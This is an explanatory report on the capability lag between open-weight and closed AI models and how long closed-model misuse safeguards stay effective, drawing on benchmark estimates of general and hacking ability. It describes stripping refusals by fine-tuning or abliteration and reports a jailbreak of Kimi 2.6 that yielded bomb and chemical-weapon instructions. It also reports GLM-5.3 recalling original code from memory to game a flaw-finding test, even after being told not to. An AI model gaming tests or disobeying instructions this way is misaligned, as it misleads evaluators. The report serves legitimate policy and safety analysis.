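# How far open-weight AI models lag closed ones, and how long misuse safeguards therefore last

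## Closed models, open weights and what safeguards depend on

A closed AI model runs on computers that its developer controls, and everyone else reaches it through the developer's app or paid interface. An open-weight model is a set of files that anyone can download, run and modify. Anthropic's Claude models are closed, and so are OpenAI's most capable ones. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, and Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, which makes GLM. So far, open-weight models have trailed closed ones in capability by some months. That delay matters for safety because developers of closed models work to stop people from using them to, say, break into computer networks or develop biological weapons, and those safeguards do little once an equally capable model is free to download.

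A model's weights are the numerical parameters that training adjusts, billions of them, which together represent what the model knows, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 753 billion. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, multiplies and adds its way through the weights, and turns the result back into text one fragment at a time. Nothing in that procedure needs the developer. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told CBS News that a model is like a helper: some companies control every interaction with the helper, and others let people take it home. (Open weight is not the same as open source, which refers to a model's source code, though some models, Kimi among them, can be both.)

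A model can also change category. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2 / GLM-5.3* reports that people could use GLM-5.3 only through Z.ai's own services for its first two weeks, in August 2026. It was in effect a closed model during that time.

### Which safeguards need the developer's server

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests by showing it many such requests paired with refusals, until it turns down similar ones. This changes the model's weights, so anyone who downloads them gets the refusals too, but can also remove them. They can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, in this case on examples of compliance, or "abliterate" it, which means editing it directly to suppress refusals. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes refusal training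 as often easy to reverse for someone who has the weights. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), says that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards, however robust those are.

Users can sometimes jailbreak even a closed model by wording a prompt so that the model answers a request it would normally refuse. Developers therefore add classifiers, which are separate programs, usually smaller models, that read the user's input or the main model's output and block whatever looks dangerous. A classifier runs alongside the model on the server and is not part of its weights. An open-weight developer can publish a classifier too, but anyone running the model on their own machine can leave it out.

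Monitoring works on a longer timescale. A developer that keeps records can search them for patterns, such as forty related questions about a pathogen over a month, which are more suspicious than a single question that may come from a student. CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic could find them partly because it runs the system they were using. When a model runs on private hardware, its developer has no records to search.

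Account bans follow from monitoring. In the same case, Anthropic banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. A ban hinders a user only if a new account is hard to get and no equivalent model is available elsewhere, and open weights threaten the second condition.

With restricted access, the developer admits only users it has vetted. Z.ai did this for a while after announcing GLM-5.3, using a tiered programme that let selected security partners work with the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The article also reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over how people modified or used the model once it was published.

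The last safeguard is withdrawal. A developer that discovers a closed model is more dangerous than it thought can switch it off, or keep it running and fix a newly found vulnerability for every user at once. People who depend on such a model object to this same power. In its launch text for the earlier GLM-5.2, reproduced in *GLM 5.2 Is Out* (2026), Z.ai complains of frontier models that are "subject to revocation at any moment".

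Of these six, only refusal training comes with the weights. The text of a licence also comes with the files. According to *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, GLM-5.3's licence allows commercial use and fine-tuning, and requires a security review only for organisations with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. Those terms might restrain a large cloud company, but a criminal will ignore them.

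AISI says monitoring, classifiers and bans cannot be "universally applied" once weights are public, though they can still be applied in some cases. Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can filter and log requests and close accounts much as Anthropic does. But anyone these measures inconvenience can move to a less strict host or run the model on their own hardware.

### Why publication is final

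A developer that regrets publishing a model can delete the files it uploaded, but not the copies other people have made. On September 6, nine days after the weights of GLM-5.3 appeared on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models, the page with Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, showed 410,074 downloads in the past month. One automated system can download the same files many times, so this figure is only a rough guide to how many copies a recall would have to reach. Other users had also posted 37 quantizations (compressed versions that need less memory) and three fine-tuned models, each a separate set of files. A copy can run without an internet connection, so the developer cannot switch it off or even learn that it exists.

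The same goes for repairs. Mindgard, an AI security firm, took a week to jailbreak Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and obtain instructions for making bombs and chemical weapons. Mindgard alerted Moonshot but had received no reply when CBS News reported the case. If the model were closed, Moonshot might have been able to solve the problem with a fix on its server. Because the weights are open, it could at best release a new version, and anyone intent on misuse would keep the old one.

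### What open weights are good for

Open weights pose a dilemma because they are also useful. AISI calls the risk of misuse from publishing dangerous models "persistent and irreversible", but lists the benefits of open weights in the same document. An organisation can run an open-weight model without sending data to the model's maker, adapt it to a particular task, and build on it without worrying that a provider will alter or retire it. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is possible only with access to the weights.

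Low prices are a large part of the appeal of open-weight models, and they are available to attackers too. AISI ran models through simulated network attacks of up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). At the developers' advertised prices, a run cost roughly $85 with either of the two Claude models it compared, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

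The main disagreement is over whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Supporters' favourite example is Hugging Face. After OpenAI's agents hacked into its servers, the company tried to investigate with closed models, but their guardrails misclassified the reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it, so the company used the open-weight GLM-5.2 instead. In July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, arguing that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and said he thought the opposite at least as likely. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, says that the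 systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article, Papadatos, finds this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as quickly as a ransomware crew, which can change its tactics in a week.

Nearly everyone in that exchange has something to sell, chips and hosting on one side and closed models on the other. The Hugging Face episode shows that safeguards on closed models can get in a defender's way at a bad moment, but one case is little evidence of the overall balance.

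### The lag and the safeguard lifetime

The lag for a given capability is the time between a closed model first reaching it and an open-weight model first reaching it. The safeguard lifetime is how long safeguards on closed models keep that capability from the people developers want to stop.

Take some capability, such as finding a flaw in a web browser and writing working attack code for it. Let C be the date on which a closed model first has the capability, and O the date on which people can first download an open-weight model that has it. The lag is O − C. From O onwards a malicious user can ignore the closed model altogether, however well its developer guards it. Therefore

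safeguard lifetime ≤ O − C.

The lag between closed and open-weight models limits how long a closed model's safeguards can prevent misuse. If a closed model reaches a dangerous level of skill in February and an open-weight model matches it in June, then refusals, classifiers, monitoring and bans on the closed model can delay someone willing to switch by at most four months.

Those months are the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2, which did about equally well on AISI's short hacking tasks. On AISI's long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. The lag between the same two developers can therefore vary by capability. Across general benchmarks, the research organisation Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed systems can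 act before the same skills spread without safeguards. On that view, even a short lag is useful if defenders use it to prepare.

The cap can mislead in both directions. First, the real lifetime may be much shorter than the lag. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, describes jailbreaking as common and relatively easy, and a safeguard that fails in its first week has a lifetime of a week, however far behind open-weight models are. A jailbroken closed model is still riskier to misuse than an open one, because it runs on a server where the developer may notice. Theft is worse than jailbreaking, because the thief has the full-strength model well before O, and refusal training is the only safeguard that comes with the weights. The safeguards keep working against everyone else unless the stolen files leak, which would make the model open-weight without its developer's consent.

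Hardware requirements can make safeguards last longer. Stored at two bytes per parameter, GLM-5.3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) gives 217 gigabytes as the minimum and calls the hardware hurdle brutal. That minimum is a little over two bits per parameter, so it presumably refers to a heavily compressed version. Even this is too large for an ordinary gaming computer, but it would hardly stop a criminal group, which can rent machines or pay a host. AISI quotes prices of tens of dollars for a very long run. The obstacle also shrinks with time. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched frontier performance within a year or less (listed in its *Open-weight models*). For attackers with no money, the safeguard lifetime may therefore be the lag plus something under a year.

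The remaining possibility is that a developer removes a dangerous capability before an open release, either by keeping the relevant material out of the training data or by training the skill away. This is consistent with the inequality, because O is the date for the capability in question and a model without that capability does not count. But it means that a lag measured on a general index may not hold for bioweapons or hacking. There is no sign that Z.ai used its two-week delay in this way. The model card published with the weights gives GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software vulnerabilities, and Axios reported the same figure on the day of the announcement. The match is weak evidence that the skill was left in, because Z.ai may have copied the earlier number, but a developer that had deliberately removed the skill would have had reason to test again.

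### The models and their dates

Nine models come up repeatedly in the evidence on the lag.

| Model | Developer | Type | Announced | Weights published, if later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | closed | November 2025 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | closed | February 2026 | |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | closed | April 2026 | |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | closed | April 2026 | |
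| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | open-weight | April 2026 | |
| GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | open-weight | by June 14, 2026 | June 16, 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open-weight | by July 2026 | planned for end of July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | open-weight | August 14, 2026 | August 28, 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | closed | September 2026 | |

The release months for the Claude models and GPT-5.5 come from AISI. The date for DeepSeek V4 Pro is inferred from AISI's statement that it came out five months after Opus 4.5. Lianhe Zaobao's *智谱发布GLM5.3 称编程能力接近Fable 5* reports that DeepSeek launched another release under the same name on August 13, and Z.ai's model card lists a version marked 0813, so test results from before that day are for the earlier model. AFP reported that OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

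Z.ai has twice announced a model first and published the weights afterwards. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Ships Its Weights* (2026) reports that the weights for GLM-5.2 came the week after the announcement, and CAISI dates their release to June 16. With GLM-5.3 the gap was two weeks. Cornelißen writes that the weights have been on Hugging Face since August 28, and 凤凰网's report, published on August 29, says that Z.ai announced their release the evening before. The safeguard lifetime runs to the day people can download the weights, so a lag measured to the announcement is too short by the length of the gap. For GLM-5.3 that is fourteen days, which is more than a tenth of a four-month lag.

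## The lag on general capability indices

To measure the lag in months, researchers score each model on an index, which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks). They then find when a closed model first reached an open-weight model's score, and count the months from that date to the open-weight model's release.

### From a score to a date

Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's general capability index. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, and no closed model beat that until Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.5, on November 18. Kimi K2.6 therefore came out five months after the first closed model to reach its level.

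Another measure is the gap in points between the best closed and the best open-weight model on a given day. On April 20 this gap was about 6 points, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro at 157.7. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. Kimi's score had not changed, and its lag was still five months. The points gap is useful to someone deciding which model to pay for, but the lag limits how long safeguards last.

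A tiny difference in score can change the lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1 came out on April 7, 2026 and scored 149.94, just under GPT-5's 150.00. The first closed model at its level is therefore GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. If GLM-5.1 had scored a tenth of a point higher, the first closed model at its level would have been Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag would have been about four and a half months. A tenth of a point is far smaller than the uncertainty in GLM-5.1's score, which has an interval of 147.6 to 157.1.

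Epoch AI draws random samples from its collection of benchmark scores and recalculates the whole index for each one. It treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed model in at least 5% of the samples. This is more generous than requiring an exact match, because a model can lose in 94 samples out of 100 and still count as level.

### Estimates since 2024

In 2024 Ben Cottier, who led Epoch AI's study of the lag, told TIME that the best open model was about a year behind. Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4.

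In October 2025, Epoch AI found a much shorter average lag of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3). Much of the difference from the earlier estimate of a year must come from the way of counting, because the new average also covers 2023 and most of 2024. The same Llama model matched GPT-4 after 16 months, but on the ECI it also matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, which was only a month old. Closed models had improved so little between those two that one open release covered more than a year of their progress. The new average is taken over many levels of capability, so it includes very short lags as well as long ones like the wait for GPT-4.

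In December 2025 UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the lag at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. For each record-setting closed model, the institute counted the months until an open model matched or passed it. The lag was four months on eight benchmarks from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which cover mathematics, coding, languages and reasoning. It was at most eight months on tasks from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of task a model can complete in half its attempts, where length is the time a human expert would need. Some closed models still had no open match when the data ended, and an average that leaves them out understates the lag.

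Two estimates appeared in May 2026. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated that between January 1 and May 28 the lag averaged four months and the gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The May figure of four months is slightly higher than October's, but this is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because it falls well within October's interval and the two averages measure different things. In October, Epoch AI averaged over levels of capability, measuring how long each took to reach open-weight models. In May, it averaged over days, measuring how far back one had to go from each day to find a closed frontier that the best open-weight model could match. That lag grows by a day whenever a day passes without a better open-weight release. Index scores from the two months are also hard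 to compare, because the whole index shifts when Epoch AI recalculates it. OpenAI's o3, for example, scored 144.2 in the October table and 147.3 in the May one.

Later estimates vary over the same range. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the Artificial Analysis index in June and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 after 3.4 months. The leading closed model at the time, Claude Fable 5, scored 9 points higher than both. In September, Epoch AI published a test of visual and spatial reasoning based on 60 photos of IKEA furniture being assembled. Open-weight models trailed by about seven months on that test, and by a similar amount on Epoch AI's separate index of hacking skills.

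| Date | Estimate | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Epoch AI, in TIME | best open and closed models | about a year |
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI since January 2023 | 3 to 3.5 months |
| December 2025 | UK AISI | Artificial Analysis index | 4 months |
| December 2025 | UK AISI | METR's task lengths | at most 8 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro on CAISI's own suite | about 8 months |
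| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 with strict matching |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | furniture assembly | about 7 months |

Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fits a line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis index, which has been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and the line reaches zero on the date in the title. Extended further, it would put open-weight models ahead of closed ones later that month. The post, from a company blog, may not be entirely serious, since it also advises readers to liquidate their pensions. Other data do not show a steady decline. UK AISI found that the lag narrowed for a year and a half up to January 2025, and that the trend since then depends on the test.

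### How eight points can be four months

Epoch AI compares the 8-point gap it found between open-weight and closed models to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those two models eight and a half months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026, which seems inconsistent with open-weight models lagging by only four months.

Epoch AI measures the lag from the most recent date on which the best closed model was no better than the open-weight model being measured. Because the closed record rises in jumps, that date falls at the end of a flat stretch between two jumps. Suppose that on the day GPT-5.5 came out, the best open-weight model had been exactly as good as GPT-5, which would have put it 8.2 points behind GPT-5.5. GPT-5 still held the closed record on November 17, the day before Gemini 3 Pro came out, so Epoch AI would count a lag of five months. Counting from GPT-5's release would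 give eight and a half months.

The 5% rule shortens the lag further. With strict matching, where the open-weight model's best estimate has to be higher than the closed model's, Epoch AI's average rises from four months to six. The gap in points suggests a similar lag. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, so a gap of 8 points equals just under seven months of progress.

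The safeguard lifetime includes the flat stretch. GPT-5's level of capability first became available in August 2025, behind OpenAI's safeguards. GLM-5.1 nearly matched that level in April 2026, so the safeguards lasted up to eight months. That upper limit is twice the headline figure of four months.

The generous rule is still useful to an official preparing for the first dangerous download, who needs to know when an open-weight model might be good enough and should not wait until it is probably better than the closed one. An early date is safer for that planning, but it does not measure how long the safeguards probably worked.

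### Four months or eight

Epoch AI estimates a lag of four months and CAISI estimates eight. Some of the difference reflects disagreement about how good open-weight models are, but a good part comes from how each organisation converts scores into months.

CAISI combines its tests with an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. If a hundred pupils each answer a number of questions, one can estimate from the record of right and wrong answers both how able each pupil is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the pupils and benchmark tasks as the questions. In the version it uses, a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

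p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model succeeds half the time on a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI scales the scores so that each additional 200 points of ability triples the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 999 and GPT-5.5 scores 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

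CAISI's choice of benchmarks matters more than this formula. DeepSeek's own technical report had V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. Its nine benchmarks show where the difference comes from. On three mathematics competitions and a test of scientific reasoning, DeepSeek's model did slightly better than Opus 4.6, and on a set of graduate-level science questions it was one percentage point behind. It fell well short on three others:

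- PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language: 44% against 60%.
- A semi-private set of abstract puzzles from ARC-AGI-2: 46% against 63%.
- Hard hacking challenges from a training platform at Arizona State University: 32% against 46%. CAISI estimated the 32% from a sample of the tasks.

CAISI weights its five domains equally. Abstract reasoning and hacking together make up two fifths of the total, and CAISI tested DeepSeek's model on only one benchmark in each. Mathematics makes up one fifth, with three benchmarks on which all the strong models score above 90%. Weighting the results mostly towards mathematics could give a much shorter lag. But CAISI committed to its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it did not choose them because DeepSeek did badly on them. Weak results in hacking and programming are also more relevant to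 misuse than strong results in competition mathematics.

The two organisations also compare different groups. Epoch AI compares open-weight models with all models, while CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones. In 2026 this makes little difference, because the best Chinese models are mostly open-weight. In principle, a strong closed model from China could shorten the lag CAISI measures, even though nobody could download it. CAISI also fits straight trend lines to the record-setting models and finds that the American line is about eight months ahead. Because a straight line has no flat stretches, this result does not depend on whether the lag is counted from the start or the end of one.

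CAISI and Epoch AI report different lags in months, but they roughly agree on how capable the models are. CAISI places the best Chinese model of April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro, near GPT-5. Epoch AI had not yet scored that model, but it placed GLM-5.1 just below GPT-5 and Kimi K2.6 slightly above it. Those two models also came out in April, eight and eight and a half months after GPT-5. If Epoch AI had counted from GPT-5's release, as CAISI does for DeepSeek's model, it would also have reported a lag of about eight months.

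### Which way the errors run

Developers can tune a model to do well on public benchmarks, or train it on text that happens to contain the questions, and its scores then overstate its ability. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open-weight developers do this more than closed developers do, which would make the measured lag too short. The best evidence comes from tests whose questions are secret. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at 8 to 10 months on eight private tests and 4 to 6 months on nine public ones.

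Tuning may not be the whole explanation, because private tests can also contain different kinds of tasks from public ones. UK AISI offers both possibilities for its own split between four months and eight. Developers behind the frontier may tune harder for well-known benchmarks, or open models may be worse at long tasks that they have to carry out on their own. CAISI's hacking result fits the second explanation. DeepSeek's model did poorly on the hacking challenges even though they come from a university platform and CAISI does not count them among its uncontaminated tests. Under either explanation, public question sets understate the lag on the kind of work an attacker needs done.

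DeepSeek's R1 is a reason not to trust benchmark scores too much. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the lag was smallest around the time of R1's release in January 2025. But Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. They think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, by contrast, can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. "Nobody" is surely an exaggeration, but if they are even roughly right, open-weight models have become much more useful since January 2025, even though the measured lag has not shrunk.

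Unreleased closed models also make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI can only score models that have enough public results, and the leading companies sometimes don't release their best models. For example, Epoch AI's table lists an "AI co-mathematician" from Google DeepMind as unreleased and without a score. A capability may exist inside a company for months before the index reflects it.

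Open-weight models can be missing too. In October 2025 Epoch AI warned that its latest estimate of the gap was probably too large, because it had no scores yet for models such as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which it expected to beat DeepSeek's R1. By May gpt-oss-120b had a score of 140.8, slightly below R1's 142.2. DeepSeek V4 Pro was still missing from the May table, so the same warning applies there.

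Poor testing would make the lag look too long. An evaluator who runs an open-weight model with the wrong settings, or with clumsy software around it, gets less out of it than a determined user would. CAISI used the settings that DeepSeek recommends and, to check its setup, reproduced the company's own result on one science benchmark. These steps rule out a gross mistake, but they don't show that CAISI got the most out of the model on long tasks, where it gave every model the same simple agent program and token budgets. Equal budgets make the comparison between models fair, but an attacker can run a cheap model for longer.

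Better software around a model can greatly improve its performance. UK AISI found that in late 2024 the best outside software raised the success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, by almost 40% compared with a basic set-up. The newest model in a basic set-up usually did no better than the previous generation's best agent. Open-weight models may therefore keep improving after their release as people build tools for them. Closed models gain from such tools too, so the effect on the lag is smaller than these figures suggest, and nobody seems to have measured that effect.

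Tuning and unreleased closed models make the measured lag too short, while missing open-weight models and poor testing make it too long. The evidence is strongest for the gap between public and private tests, which three separate analyses found. Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate of how long a general level of skill is available only from closed models, with their safeguards. Six to eight months fits the strict version of Epoch AI's method, CAISI's evaluation, METR's tasks and the furniture test. This is still an average over many skills, and the lag for any one of them may be much shorter or longer.

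### On a gaming computer

In August 2025, Epoch AI looked at models that people can run at home on a single top-end gaming graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, which it priced at under $2,500. The largest have about 33 billion parameters, less than a twentieth of GLM-5.3's 753 billion. These models matched the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Alibaba's Qwen3 30B-A3B is typical. The July 2025 version scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index, one point more than OpenAI's o1, which had given closed models a clear lead the previous December. In less than eight months, a level of capability that had required OpenAI's computers was available on a graphics card in a home computer. The best models had improved by then, and GPT-5 scored 69 a week after Qwen's release.

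The 6 to 12 months are counted from the closed model's release. They already include the time larger open-weight models take to catch up, so adding the two lags would count that time twice. Measured by general benchmarks, safeguards on closed models last up to about a year against someone who has a good gaming computer and doesn't want to leave traces with a hosting company, and several months less against someone willing to rent a server.

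This finding is weaker than those for large models. Epoch AI cautions that developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular benchmarks, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The comparison also relies largely on exam-style questions and users' votes for the better of two chatbot answers. A small model may do well on both and still fail at a task that takes hundreds of steps, such as breaking into a network.

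## The lag in tests of hacking ability

Evaluators can test hacking ability fairly directly, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. An attacker has to find a flaw in software, then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the owner never allowed. Often the attacker must then work through a network to reach anything worth stealing. By the autumn of 2026, open-weight models were roughly level with many closed ones at finding flaws and about five months behind at writing exploits. They were further behind at completing long attacks on their own.

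### AISI's four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones in hacking by four to seven months. It had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

Part of the new estimate comes from 70 short, self-contained problems in areas such as cryptography and taking programs apart to see how they work. AISI grades them by the expertise they require: 18 need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years' experience in the field, 19 need three to ten, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each problem, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four grades, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

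The rest comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that experts build for practice attacks. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times and counted the steps completed. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 but then stalled, so it finished level with Opus 4.5, a lag of nearly seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and below the frontier. DeepSeek's lag on the range is therefore longer than seven months, and AISI's upper figure holds only for GLM-5.2.

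AISI has only a few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the short problems. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because the next step needs more hacking skill or because the model can't sustain a long plan. Nobody defends the simulated network, and a model isn't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated their ability.

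The estimate also describes only past lag. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 and earlier. In April, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023, and AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will make similar jumps.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) supports the lower figure. CAISI combined two current hacking benchmarks with two older ones and found GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In general ability, GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older, so its lag was shorter in hacking than in general ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed the opposite pattern in CAISI's earlier tests, with hacking among its weakest areas. An estimate of the hacking lag based on a general index could therefore be too high or too low.

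### Finding flaws

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August, it claimed to have caught up. Baptista and Chen report in Reuters that the company put its model at 84.5% on CyberGym and Mythos 5 at 83.8%. Mythos 5 is a later version of Mythos that Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations. Nobody had independently verified the scores at the time.

Even if they are right, CyberGym can't settle how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that the benchmark consists of 1,507 known flaws. For each one, the model reads a description of a flaw someone else has found and has to write code that makes the program crash. Epoch AI also suspects that the test is essentially saturated, meaning that the best models score about as high as its faults allow. According to Z.ai's model card, GLM-5.3 had unlimited time for each task.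 An attacker might too, but this makes its scores hard to compare with those from timed runs.

Other tests are closer to a real search for flaws. The security firm Semgrep had models look for one common type of flaw in web software. GLM-5.2 and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, both scored low on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, GLM-5.2 scored about 39% and Claude Code 32 to 37%.

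A newer test, which the Israeli firm A Security released on November 23, used web applications built for the test, so no model could have seen them in training. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the planted flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86% per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once in three runs. The best of the five closed models, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, also found 86%. Each application had 14 flaws, so the ranking at the top depends on a single flaw, 13 found versus 12. A Security also gave every model the same 100 leads and ran them all inside its own attack software, which would spare a weaker model much of the searching. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, so the test did not include Mythos.

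Some evidence also comes from real networks. Metz's *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* describes a three-month contest to find security holes in the systems of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. The winning company, Tenzai, used Z.ai's open-weight models. The people and software around a model also affect the result, but the win at least shows that a closed model was not necessary.

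The lag is short here partly because older models could already find many flaws. Epoch AI cites a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. It also reports that Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned. Searching is also easy to divide among many cheap runs, each covering a different part of the code. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage lies more in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious, which saves defenders a lot of work, and presumably attackers too.

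Tests that use public code can overstate a model's hacking ability, because the model may remember the original code. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports on a study by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs it examined, code that the model reconstructed from memory had contributed to the answer. A model that remembers the original program can compare it with the altered one, which is much easier than understanding why a piece of code is dangerous. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models and may not change the lag much. In a separate test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory after Irregular told it not to.

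### Writing exploits

*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes ExploitBench, the main public test of exploit writing, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. A model receives a flawed version of V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Google Chrome, and the patch that repairs the flaw. It has 300 turns to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test covers 41 known flaws, and for each one a program checks for 16 achievements, from reaching the faulty code to full code execution, where the attacker can run any code in the V8 process. The score is the percentage of these achievements that a model reaches.

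In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) added a score for Kimi K3. In August, Z.ai published its own figures for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5.

| Model | Type | ExploitBench score (%) | Tester or company reporting the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | closed | 78.0 | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | closed | 57.2 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | open-weight | 54.4 | Z.ai |
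| GPT-5.5 | closed | 40.7 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 38.1 | CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | open-weight | 32 | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 21.4 | CAISI |

The averages hide a large difference in what an attacker could use. Kimi K3 scored more than half as high as Mythos Preview, but UK AISI and CAISI found that it achieved full code execution on none of the 41 flaws, compared with an average of 20 for the most capable closed models. Its points came from crashes and partial control. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model before publishing the weights, the two institutes could run only a few tests, and their overall hacking score for it is based on this benchmark alone.

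GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced a month after Kimi K3 came out, did much better. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, counting only complete exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 in 410 attempts and Mythos Preview produced 56, according to Kumari (2026) in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Chance could easily account for the difference between these rates of 12% and 14%.

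However, a similar success rate doesn't mean that the models can exploit the same number of flaws. If each model had ten attempts at each of the 41 flaws, or 410 in total, GLM-5.3's 50 successes could come from exploiting five flaws every time or all 41 once or twice each. In the earlier test by Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 different flaws. An attacker with a particular target needs a model that can exploit a flaw in that target, and the overall success rate is a poor guide to whether a model can.

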